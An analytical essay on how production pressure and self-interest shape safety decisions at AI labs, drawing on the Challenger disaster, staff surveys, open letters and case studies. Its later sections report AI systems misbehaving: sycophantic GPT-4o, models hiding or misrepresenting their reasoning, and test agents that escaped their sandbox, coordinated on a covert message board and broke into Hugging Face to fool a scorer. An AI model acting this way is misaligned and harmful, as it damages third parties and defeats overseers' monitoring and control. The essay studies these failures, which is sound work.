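| False assurance | A wish to believe the comforting explanation | The habit of judging new problems by earlier ones |
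| Structural secrecy | A reason to soften bad news or keep quiet | Too much information, divided among too many people |
| Weak oversight | Inspectors who depend on the company they inspect | Outsiders who know less than insiders |

Some of the Challenger evidence clearly belongs in the last column. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior officials relied on summaries. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of the O-rings shrank to one page as it moved up the hierarchy, and the warning about cold disappeared. In December, a Thiokol manager named Brian Russell recommended closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system, although his colleagues were still trying to solve it. When the Commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, the system listed the problem as closed, an entry that Mulloy later called an error.

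Self-interest could also favor caution. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if Thiokol didn't fix the seals soon. On the night before the launch, the same wish to keep NASA satisfied gave Thiokol a reason to drop its objection to launching. Thiokol's engineers and managers all depended on that contract, so their financial stake alone can't explain why they disagreed about the launch. Their roles probably also mattered, as they did for the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments. Lund, for example, changed his recommendation after a colleague asked him to think like a manager.

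William Lucas, Marshall's director, was not on the conference call. He heard the next morning that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the weather, but that everyone now agreed to launch. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and paying him differently would not have given him that information.

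## What AI staff say in surveys, interviews and open letters

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations whose work included making AI products fairer or more accountable for their paper *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and some volunteers put their careers at risk by investigating possible bias in models close to deployment. Interviewees most often said that their employers acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out.

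Employers usually judged the staff in Rakova and colleagues' study on work that brought in revenue, so preventing harm earned them little credit, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of unmeasured work would predict. At a workshop where the researchers presented early results, several groups asked for the power to veto an AI system without being overruled.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them ethics staff at technology companies. Few described open hostility. One recalled product teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product managers controlled the time and money, and they often consulted ethics staff only after a model was trained, when changes would delay the launch. One intern faced a burden of proof similar to the one Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. He had to look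 for proof that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by reducing it, and he never saw anyone find such proof.

The interviewees wanted reviews early in development and the authority to require changes before launch. Without that authority, individuals bore the risk of reporting problems. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one to discover a problem just before or after a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it.

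Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Even if all 25 interviewees had described launch pressure, the share among the 150 could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. Most interviewees had the job of raising objections, whereas the team lead with the Thursday launch would be the person hearing them. One interviewee, a director, was closer to her position. He said ethical issues rarely surfaced because his company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly criticized the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting his employer or may have believed what he said.

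### What engineers feel able to do

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns in software work and interviewed 21 of them. Concerns were harder to resolve when they threatened more of the business. One engineer reported a problem in a safety simulation for construction cranes, and his company quickly investigated and found a data entry error. The same engineer objected to a feature that rounded off GPS coordinates and would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him.

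Widder and colleagues found that savings made it easier for people to object, while dependents and work visas made it harder. An engineer who loses a sponsored job may have to leave the country unless they quickly find another. Some people also found it harder to raise a concern with a friendly boss. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their results can't show how common such concerns are. They also warn that participants may remember events in a way that flatters them.

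Later surveys leave much the same gap. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 software developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". The task was hypothetical and broadly worded, so the 74% shows that refusal is not most developers' first response, but it doesn't show what they would do about a specific danger. Probably few of the respondents had worked at a frontier lab.

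AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has designed an anonymous survey on what stops staff from speaking up at six large AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AIWI plans to publish the results. Anonymity makes candor safer but makes it harder to confirm that respondents work where they say they do, so the survey includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. The respondents will still be volunteers, who may not be typical of staff. AIWI has also collected sixteen cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. These cases show that some staff see serious problems, but the collection excludes concerns that managers resolved and concerns that no journalist published.

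### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research, but asked nothing of their own employers. They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

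akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved the list of signers and their comments from the first day. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace of AI puts "pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", although he didn't think progress was dangerously fast yet. Jon Wolverton of Google felt that competition forced all the labs to minimize their work on catastrophic risks. This is useful testimony that people inside the labs feel the pressure described in the racing models. But they tend to describe it as a pressure on companies, and say much less about their own pay or promotion.

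The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from that evening:

| Company | Signers | Employees, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, and little can be inferred from them about the people who didn't sign. Some may not have seen the letter yet, and others may have disagreed with it, thought it too weak or worried about the consequences. The organizers also seem to have concentrated on senior staff.

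Signing the letter probably posed little career risk for many people. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers, or 24%, withheld their names, so some of them probably expected repercussions from their employer or strangers online.

Signing was also compatible with self-interest. A slowdown that binds every lab lets each keep its position, so an employee who cared only about her shares might prefer it to racing. A letter asking her own lab to slow down alone would have better tested what she would give up. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter that came closer to this. In it, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon.

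The wording of "Pacing the Frontier" also makes it hard to tell how worried each signer was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extinction risk from AI, objected that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break into other companies or machines that replace humanity. thezvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because it let people with different beliefs sign. In September, one signer, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, wrote much more bluntly that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune (2026).

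### Doubts about the strongest models

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, for the news site Axios, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

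The sources disagreed on a remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted companies to stop training new models, and one proposal was for companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only limited access to them. Keeping a model internal would reduce misuse by customers, but Anthropic's spokesperson replied that doing so "doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

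Going by the LinkedIn figures, two dozen people would be about one in 670 of the two companies' employees, and some of the sources may not have been employees. People who are content with a release have little reason to call a reporter, and a reporter has less reason to write about them. The sources' financial interests could favor either side, because a delayed release may cost a company revenue, but a story about models too powerful to release can make it look more valuable. Two dozen people are too many to dismiss as one disgruntled team, so their account is good evidence of a real dispute, though it can't show which side most staff are on.

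### How a careful workforce can build a reckless company

Even if most employees shared these doubts, their company might not act on them, and nobody would have to plan this. A company that cared only about money would lose everything whether it went bankrupt or destroyed the world, so it would risk destroying the world to avoid certain bankruptcy. Its employees would not, but each knows that the company can replace one person who refuses. If they all refused together, the company would have to stop, but nobody wants to go first. Managers can also limit knowledge of the danger to a small team.

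Widder and colleagues found evidence for and against the claim that refusing work is pointless. One person turned down a contract on ethical grounds, learned that the company had hired someone else, and wished they had taken the contract and done a bad job. Another was the only capable software developer on a project and thought that leaving had probably ended it. Individual refusal may therefore matter more at frontier labs, where some researchers are very hard to replace, than at ordinary software firms.

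Hiring and departures can make objections rarer. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, half of them very worried about catastrophe, and doubles in size in a year. If 10% of all staff leave and only a fifth of new hires are very worried, the worried share falls from 50% to about 34%. If 10% still leave, but worried staff leave at twice the rate of their colleagues and half of new hires are very worried, the share falls only to 49%. In a company growing this fast, hiring matters far more than resignations, although resignations get most of the publicity. Resignations can still do more damage than these percentages suggest if the people who leave have authority.

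An OpenAI employee has offered a less sinister explanation. He says most people at any company have no strong beliefs about where its work is heading, and care more about their pay, colleagues and families. A company that roughly doubles every year, as he says OpenAI has, will end up with many such people without screening anyone out. He also says that most of the colleagues who worried about extinction and left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy, and that firings over such worries were extremely rare. Critics reply that OpenAI began with an unusual number of people who did have strong beliefs. If worried people won't join and those already inside feel sidelined, the company is selecting against them, even if nobody intended it.

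Self-selection clearly doesn't keep everyone who is worried about AI from working at AI companies. OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety both signed "Pacing the Frontier", along with hundreds of their colleagues. But the signatures don't measure how many worried people never applied.

### Is safety work mainly for show?

A harsher view is that safety work at the labs mostly serves the company's image of itself. On this view, the researchers are sincere, and the company funds them generously as long as they don't interfere with building more powerful models. When safety conflicts with that goal, the company would drop the safety commitment and find a respectable reason for doing so. Employees who accepted the reason would stay, and the others would leave.

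Defenders of lab safety work reply that it can be valuable without delaying anything. Teams building more capable models hate safety reviews that postpone a release, but they mind much less if a safety team takes 5% of the company's computing power, which can support a lot of good research. The company may get some favorable publicity from the research, but this doesn't make the research worse. An employee can also do this work while openly disagreeing with the company, without inventing excuses for everything it does.

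The reply is convincing about research but weak about release decisions. A method for detecting deception in models could help everyone, even if the company that paid for it had mixed motives. But the team lead needed someone who could make her wait three weeks, and a safety team that survives by never delaying a launch can't do that. The harsher view may also be hard to disprove, since its supporters can dismiss any safety measure as one that required little sacrifice. The best way to test it is to see what a lab does when safety requires a large sacrifice, and staff testimony alone can't settle that.

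### Can people report their own bias?

A well-designed anonymous survey can reduce the fear and loyalty that can keep people from saying what they think, but it can't reveal a bias that respondents haven't noticed. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment, for example, greatly underestimated how much their role had influenced them. An AI developer could make the same mistake, honestly answering that her shares had influenced her "a little" when they had influenced her a lot.

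*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they often didn't realize how many ethical decisions they made. Developers who do notice that self-interest biases their decisions may find it easier to describe this in general terms. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees said that with a family to support, "you" can talk yourself into believing that you have no choice.

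Asking staff about their colleagues might get around this, but the negotiators Babcock and Loewenstein studied readily expected their opponents to be biased. An employee who lost an argument about a launch may likewise mistake an honest disagreement for greed. Questions about events would probably be more reliable than questions about motives. A survey could ask staff how often in the past year they wanted more time for a safety test, whether they asked for it, and whether they got it. Researchers with access to a lab's launch dates and test logs could then check the answers.

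## Lab cases of rushed testing and competition for rankings

Journalists, researchers and court witnesses have described three episodes at OpenAI and one at Meta in enough detail to compare explanations. Self-interest may have influenced the people involved, but they may also have made honest mistakes or reasonably judged that the risk was low.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. That July, the Washington Post (republished in the Sun Journal) reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Three people said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. Sources told Fortune (2024) that staff had nine days for safety testing.

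A member of the team that ran the tests gave the Post a more reassuring account. He had realized in April that time would be short, and had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o. The team rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in different cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyze the results. He said a week was enough to finish the tests, but admitted that the schedule was "squeezed" and that the team didn't want to repeat it. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

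OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before testing began. This is less damning than it sounds, because under the fallback plan the company would have had a version of GPT-4o to launch regardless of the test results. The warning to the advisory group is more worrying, because a fallback plan only works if someone recognizes an alarming result in time.

Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, which makes a short test easier to defend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of models staff expect to pass are dangerous. If a thorough test catches 90% of those and a hurried test catches 60%, hurrying raises the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 0.2% to 0.8%. Confident staff might accept either figure, even though the second is four times as high.

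The spokesperson promised more time for future tests, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had recently been getting only days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and found that the tests had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told the newsletter that even from inside the company, they "could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

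The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. Testers can reuse methods they once had to invent, and automated tests take less time than human ones. A modest update also needs less testing than a new generation of models.

Poor planning could explain the GPT-4o schedule, since OpenAI had little experience with the new process. It is a less convincing explanation for 2025, because by then the company had experienced a rushed schedule. William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, had already noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet launch dates. The reports are therefore good evidence of production pressure, and they cite competition with other labs as a cause. They don't show that anyone's pay or shares affected a decision, and an impartial developer who feared a reckless rival might have hurried too. They also don't show that GPT-4o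 caused any of the catastrophic harms it was tested for.

### An update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's staff saw that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

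OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model learns to write responses that earn high scores from several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

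Before the launch, automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time, but had no test for it in its launch process. OpenAI chose the favorable results over the testers' unease and launched, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to trust the metrics over the testers.

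The favorable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because people often like flattery and a flattering model can do well in a test of whether users like it. Testing the update on ten times as many users would have made the result more precise without revealing the problem. The testers, like Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, had a concern but no figures to support it.

This case was mostly an honest mistake. OpenAI expected a subtle change, could reverse it and did so within days, and mentioned no deadline or competing launch in its account. Judging a change in tone to be low-risk would usually be reasonable. It was less reasonable here because many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use OpenAI says it had not focused on enough. The company acknowledged that sycophancy could affect users' mental health but did not report whether anyone had been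 harmed.

Commercial interest may still have influenced the decision indirectly, through the choice of what to measure. A company that depends on its users has more reason to measure whether they like a model than whether it agrees with them too much. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort shifts toward whatever the employer measures, and that could have happened here even if everyone who read the results was impartial. OpenAI also wrote this account itself, and a gap in its tests is a less embarrassing explanation than a wish to please customers. But it chose to disclose the testers' doubts, even though they made the decision look worse.

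OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good. If it keeps that promise, testers will no longer need quantitative evidence to stop an update.

### A Llama for the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a version of its Maverick model ranked second there, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The ranked version, which gave expressive answers full of emojis, was different from the one Meta had released. The Verge reported that Meta described it in fine print as an "experimental chat version", "optimized for conversationality". The public version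 later scored below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Two days after the release, the site's operator said Meta should have made the customization clearer, and promised to update its rules. Meta said it experiments with many versions. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labeled this one correctly.

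Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site in the month before the launch. A lab that does this can publish the best score and withdraw the others. The operator, now called Arena, disputed several of the paper's claims:

| Claim by Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few favored labs test many versions privately | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any lab can submit as many versions as capacity allows |
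| In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes |
| Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them | The margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise |

Arena is right about the simulation. Elsewhere, the same paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, which is hard to reconcile with 100 points for ten. But a lab could still exploit the noise in the scores. In the experiment with identical copies, each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, a lab testing 27 identical copies could expect the luckiest to score about 20 points too high. Arena's lower figure assumes more votes, which reduce the effect of luck, and new votes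 after the release gradually remove what remains of it.

New votes wouldn't have corrected the Llama 4 ranking, though, because voters may have preferred the experimental version. Willison objects that Arena's reply didn't address labs choosing the best of dozens of versions and quietly withdrawing the others. That practice resembles the selective publication that Oostrom found in drug trials.

Competing for rankings can also divert effort from making a better model. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored that test. Both sides have an interest here. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena presumably wants the large labs to keep submitting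 models.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave a harsher account of Llama 4. According to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun isn't a neutral witness, since he disagreed with Meta's research strategy and was leaving to found his own company. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier blamed differences between cloud services when others couldn't reproduce the results, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

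The desire for prestige explains the Llama 4 episode better than an honest mistake does, because someone at Meta had to prepare a separate version and submit it. It is easier to defend a judgment that this would do little harm, since nobody's safety depended on the ranking. The submission mainly harmed people who chose the released model because of a score from the separate version. The label makes it hard to call the submission outright deception, although LeCun's account, if true, would make the team's conduct more like that of the colleague who deletes the 53% run.

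The tactic also backfired. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. Outsiders discovered the switch quickly because they could try the public model. They would be much less likely to notice if a lab ran its safety evaluations on one version and released another, especially if the tests were confidential.

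### Murati's testimony about Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024 for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission. In May 2026, the court played a video of sworn testimony by Mira Murati, who had left OpenAI in 2024. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her account of a disagreement over an OpenAI GPT model. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

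Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021. She testified that what Kwon and Altman were saying "were not the same thing". After checking with him, she made sure the model went through the board.

Another witness, former board member Tasha McCauley, supported part of this account. She testified that Altman had been dishonest about the legal department and the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, according to an article on Sarkari Forms. If she was describing the same episode, she may have learned of it from Murati, so the two accounts may not be independent. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. That would contradict Murati's account if both meant the same model.

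Asked in court whether he always told the truth, Altman said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). But he also called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", Dupré reports in *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*. In a later legal brief, his lawyers objected to Molo's questioning, Tech Brew reports. Responding to Musk's wider accusation, Altman argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

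Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that Musk, who owns the competing AI company xAI, was mainly trying to undermine a rival. Murati also runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But she testified under oath, described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", and criticized the board for firing him in 2023, so she doesn't seem to have simply wanted to help Musk win.

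Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict was based on the time limit, so it did not settle whether Altman had misled Murati.

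If Altman knew that his statement was false, his conduct went beyond ordinary self-interest. The team lead with the Thursday launch believes her own memo, but someone who invents a legal clearance knows that the rule may apply and deceives the people responsible for applying it. Even if Altman had good reason to think the model was safe, that wouldn't excuse deceiving them, because he could have openly argued for an exemption.

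Altman might also have made an honest mistake, by misunderstanding a lawyer or hearing a tentative answer as a firm one, which is easier to do when the answer is welcome. Murati doubted him enough to check with Kwon, and Kwon's answer is evidence that the statement was wrong, but it doesn't show what Altman believed when he made it. Requiring lawyers to send any exemption directly to the safety board, in writing, would guard against both lies and misunderstandings without relying on someone like Murati to check.

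## The warnings before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem in May, June and early July, and two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the break-in.

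OpenAI published its account in a technical report on August 26. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so it relied on keeping them off the internet. The agents got around this by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and also used it as a message board. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part.

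| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
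| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs |
| July 7 | Repairs were in place | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
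| July 19–20 | A new alert, then evidence that OpenAI's agents were the intruders | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI discovered its role a week after the break-in ended.

### An answer about the schedule

The New York Times reported on the two employees in September. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of the story, they wrote in emails that they worried OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The Times saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, but the claim that OpenAI added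 no security measures afterwards rests on the employees' word.

According to a Chinese-language story from 凤凰网, staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and the two employees said the company either ignored such concerns or acted too slowly. Employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman isn't deeply involved. The story doesn't name the executives who answered the emails.

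OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers find. He said that OpenAI kept improving its security but needed to move faster, and that it had slowed some of its AI development. In his reply, he didn't dispute the exchange with the two employees.

Executives had received the warning, so scattered information can't explain this decision. They may have thought a breakout was unlikely, but the answer the Times reports was about the release schedule, not the size of the risk. Hindsight can't have affected what the emails said, because they were written months earlier, but it probably affected which emails reporters looked for. Nobody has published how many other warnings the executives received, or how many of those were about problems that never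 happened.

The two employees were right that monitoring was weak. OpenAI had tools that searched models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it used them mostly on models that helped its staff write code, and less on research tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what these agents had done. The Times doesn't report what kind of monitoring the employees had asked for, so the monitoring they wanted might not have caught the agents.

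The release deadline also had less to do with the break-in than the emails suggest, because no launch date depended on the research model that did most of the damage. Pressure to release other models may still have left the test environment poorly monitored for every model, but this is an inference, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention the emails.

### What staff knew in May and June

OpenAI doesn't say which team saw agents on the internet in late May, or whom that team told. By June 27, responders had also found the message board. Yet OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6, the existence of the board and the importance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". At least two groups of staff had seen things that these leaders apparently hadn't heard about.

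This is what Vaughan called structural secrecy, and it is better evidence that the problem exists at an AI lab than the resignations Barkett and colleagues cited. The explanation is also convenient for OpenAI's leaders, because it makes them look uninformed instead of careless. OpenAI wrote the account, and no outsider has checked this part of it.

Staff may also have underestimated what they saw. OpenAI calls cheating by models a common problem in training and says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has observed. To a team that regularly sees models take shortcuts, an agent that goes online to find a missing file could look like one more shortcut, much as NASA's engineers saw a burned O-ring as one more burn. The eventual attack surprised specialists too, including an outside investigator who wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But the team in May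 had already seen agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to, which was reason enough to tell the security team even if nobody foresaw a coordinated attack.

On June 27 the responders knew that agents were communicating and moving around the network, so missing information is only part of the explanation. They don't seem to have known that agents had obtained administrator rights the day before. According to OpenAI, staff discovered this only on July 5, so it would be unfair to judge the responders as if they had known.

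They had also received an alert about hacking and traced it to a hacking test. Stopping a run can be justified even when a test seems to explain the alert innocently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such alert in 200 signals a real breakout. A responder who never stops a run will be right 99.5% of the time and may come to trust her judgment. But if stopping a run costs $100,000 and a breakout costs $50 million, she should stop the run whenever the chance of a breakout is above 0.2%, and here it is 0.5%.

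Nobody has reported that a deadline influenced the on-call staff, or that they feared annoying the researchers whose run they would have stopped. They may have lacked a clear rule. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers were instead expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

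### Restarting after two days

By July 5, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure. Staff removed the shared credential the agents had used, blocked the flawed parts of the service, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. They resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were on the internet again early on July 8.

The defense that the danger was clear only in hindsight is weaker for this decision than for the one on June 27, because an administrator-level compromise was serious by the standards of the time. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

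Leaders who didn't know about the message board could have thought the problem was a software flaw that staff had now fixed. If they had known, they might have realized that agents were sharing discoveries with one another, so closing one route might not be enough. But the responders had found the message board eight days earlier, and asking them about it should not have taken long.

Underestimation fits the restart well. OpenAI's account of July 5 and 6 lists repairs to one service and doesn't mention anyone asking whether the test environment as a whole could still contain such capable models. NASA's Lawrence Mulloy had likewise explained a single O-ring burn instead of questioning his analysis.

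The quick restart also looks like haste. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving so fast that they weren't "taking the time to do things well". She supported the attempt to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, so she isn't a neutral judge of the company. We also can't conclude much from the two days without knowing what staff were waiting for. The restart looks like production pressure if a release depended on the results, but if nobody needed them soon, staff probably just believed that the repairs were enough.

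OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, a day after it found evidence that its agents were responsible. It deserves credit for the speed, but this is weak evidence that the company put openness above its own interests. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept quiet for long.

### What the two reports leave out

On the same day as OpenAI's report, the evaluation group METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an assessment it conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the data. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents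 had joined the attack.

According to both reports, unsolvable tasks contributed to the attack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators have said that some tasks may be impossible. OpenAI doesn't say whether its staff knew this when they started the runs, or why they gave agents so much time to work on these tasks.

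OpenAI and METR describe the agents' aims differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. It also found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer, which they believed would check how they had obtained the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

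METR's assessment is much less useful for judging the staff's decisions. OpenAI limited it to June 26 through July 13, which excludes what the team saw in late May, and almost every transcript the investigators read dates from July 7 or later. The agreed questions covered the agents and the test, not the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what staff did on June 27 and between July 5 and 7.

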